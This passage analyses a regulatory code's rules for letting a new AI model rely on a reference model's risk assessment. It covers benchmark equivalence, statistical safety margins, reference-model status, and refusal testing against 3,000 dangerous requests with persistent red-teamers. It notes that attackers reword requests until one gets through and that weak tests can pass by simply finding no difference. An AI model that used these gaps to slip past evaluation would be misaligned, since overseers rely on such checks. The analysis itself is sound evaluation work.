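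The benchmark evidence doesn't meet even the first of the four grades of equivalence, because the new model may score lower. This is reasonable for the Code, whose purpose is to limit risk rather than guarantee the same answers, since a less capable model is often less dangerous. But a capability score doesn't measure whether a model will help with an attack. Two models can score the same on hacking knowledge while one refuses dangerous requests and the other answers them.

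The third condition covers such differences only if the provider knows of them or has other grounds for concern. It doesn't specify a test to look for them, so a provider could meet it by failing to find a difference. An ordinary significance test has the same weakness. The Code calls for a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for measurement error and missing information, but gives no number. On a benchmark with 200 questions and 10% flips, a copy with the same score as the reference could be up to 3.7 points more capable, using a one-sided 95% bound. To apply the margin rigorously, a provider would set the largest acceptable increase in advance and show that this upper bound is below it.

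The rules on reference models are stricter in some ways. The reference must have gone through the full risk assessment or been on the market before the chapter was published, though a model that qualifies by its release date may never have been fully assessed. The provider must also know the reference well and have no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. If the reference loses its status as a safe reference, the provider has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped. Each comparison applies to a single version of a model, so the result shouldn't automatically cover a compressed or fine-tuned copy.

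A provider could add direct evidence about refusals by collecting 3,000 dangerous requests that the reference model refuses and checking that the new model refuses them all. If it does, the rate of new failures on similar requests chosen at random should be no more than about 0.1%. But attackers keep rewording a request until one version works, so this limit doesn't apply to how often they succeed. The provider therefore also needs testers who search for failures as persistently as an attacker would.
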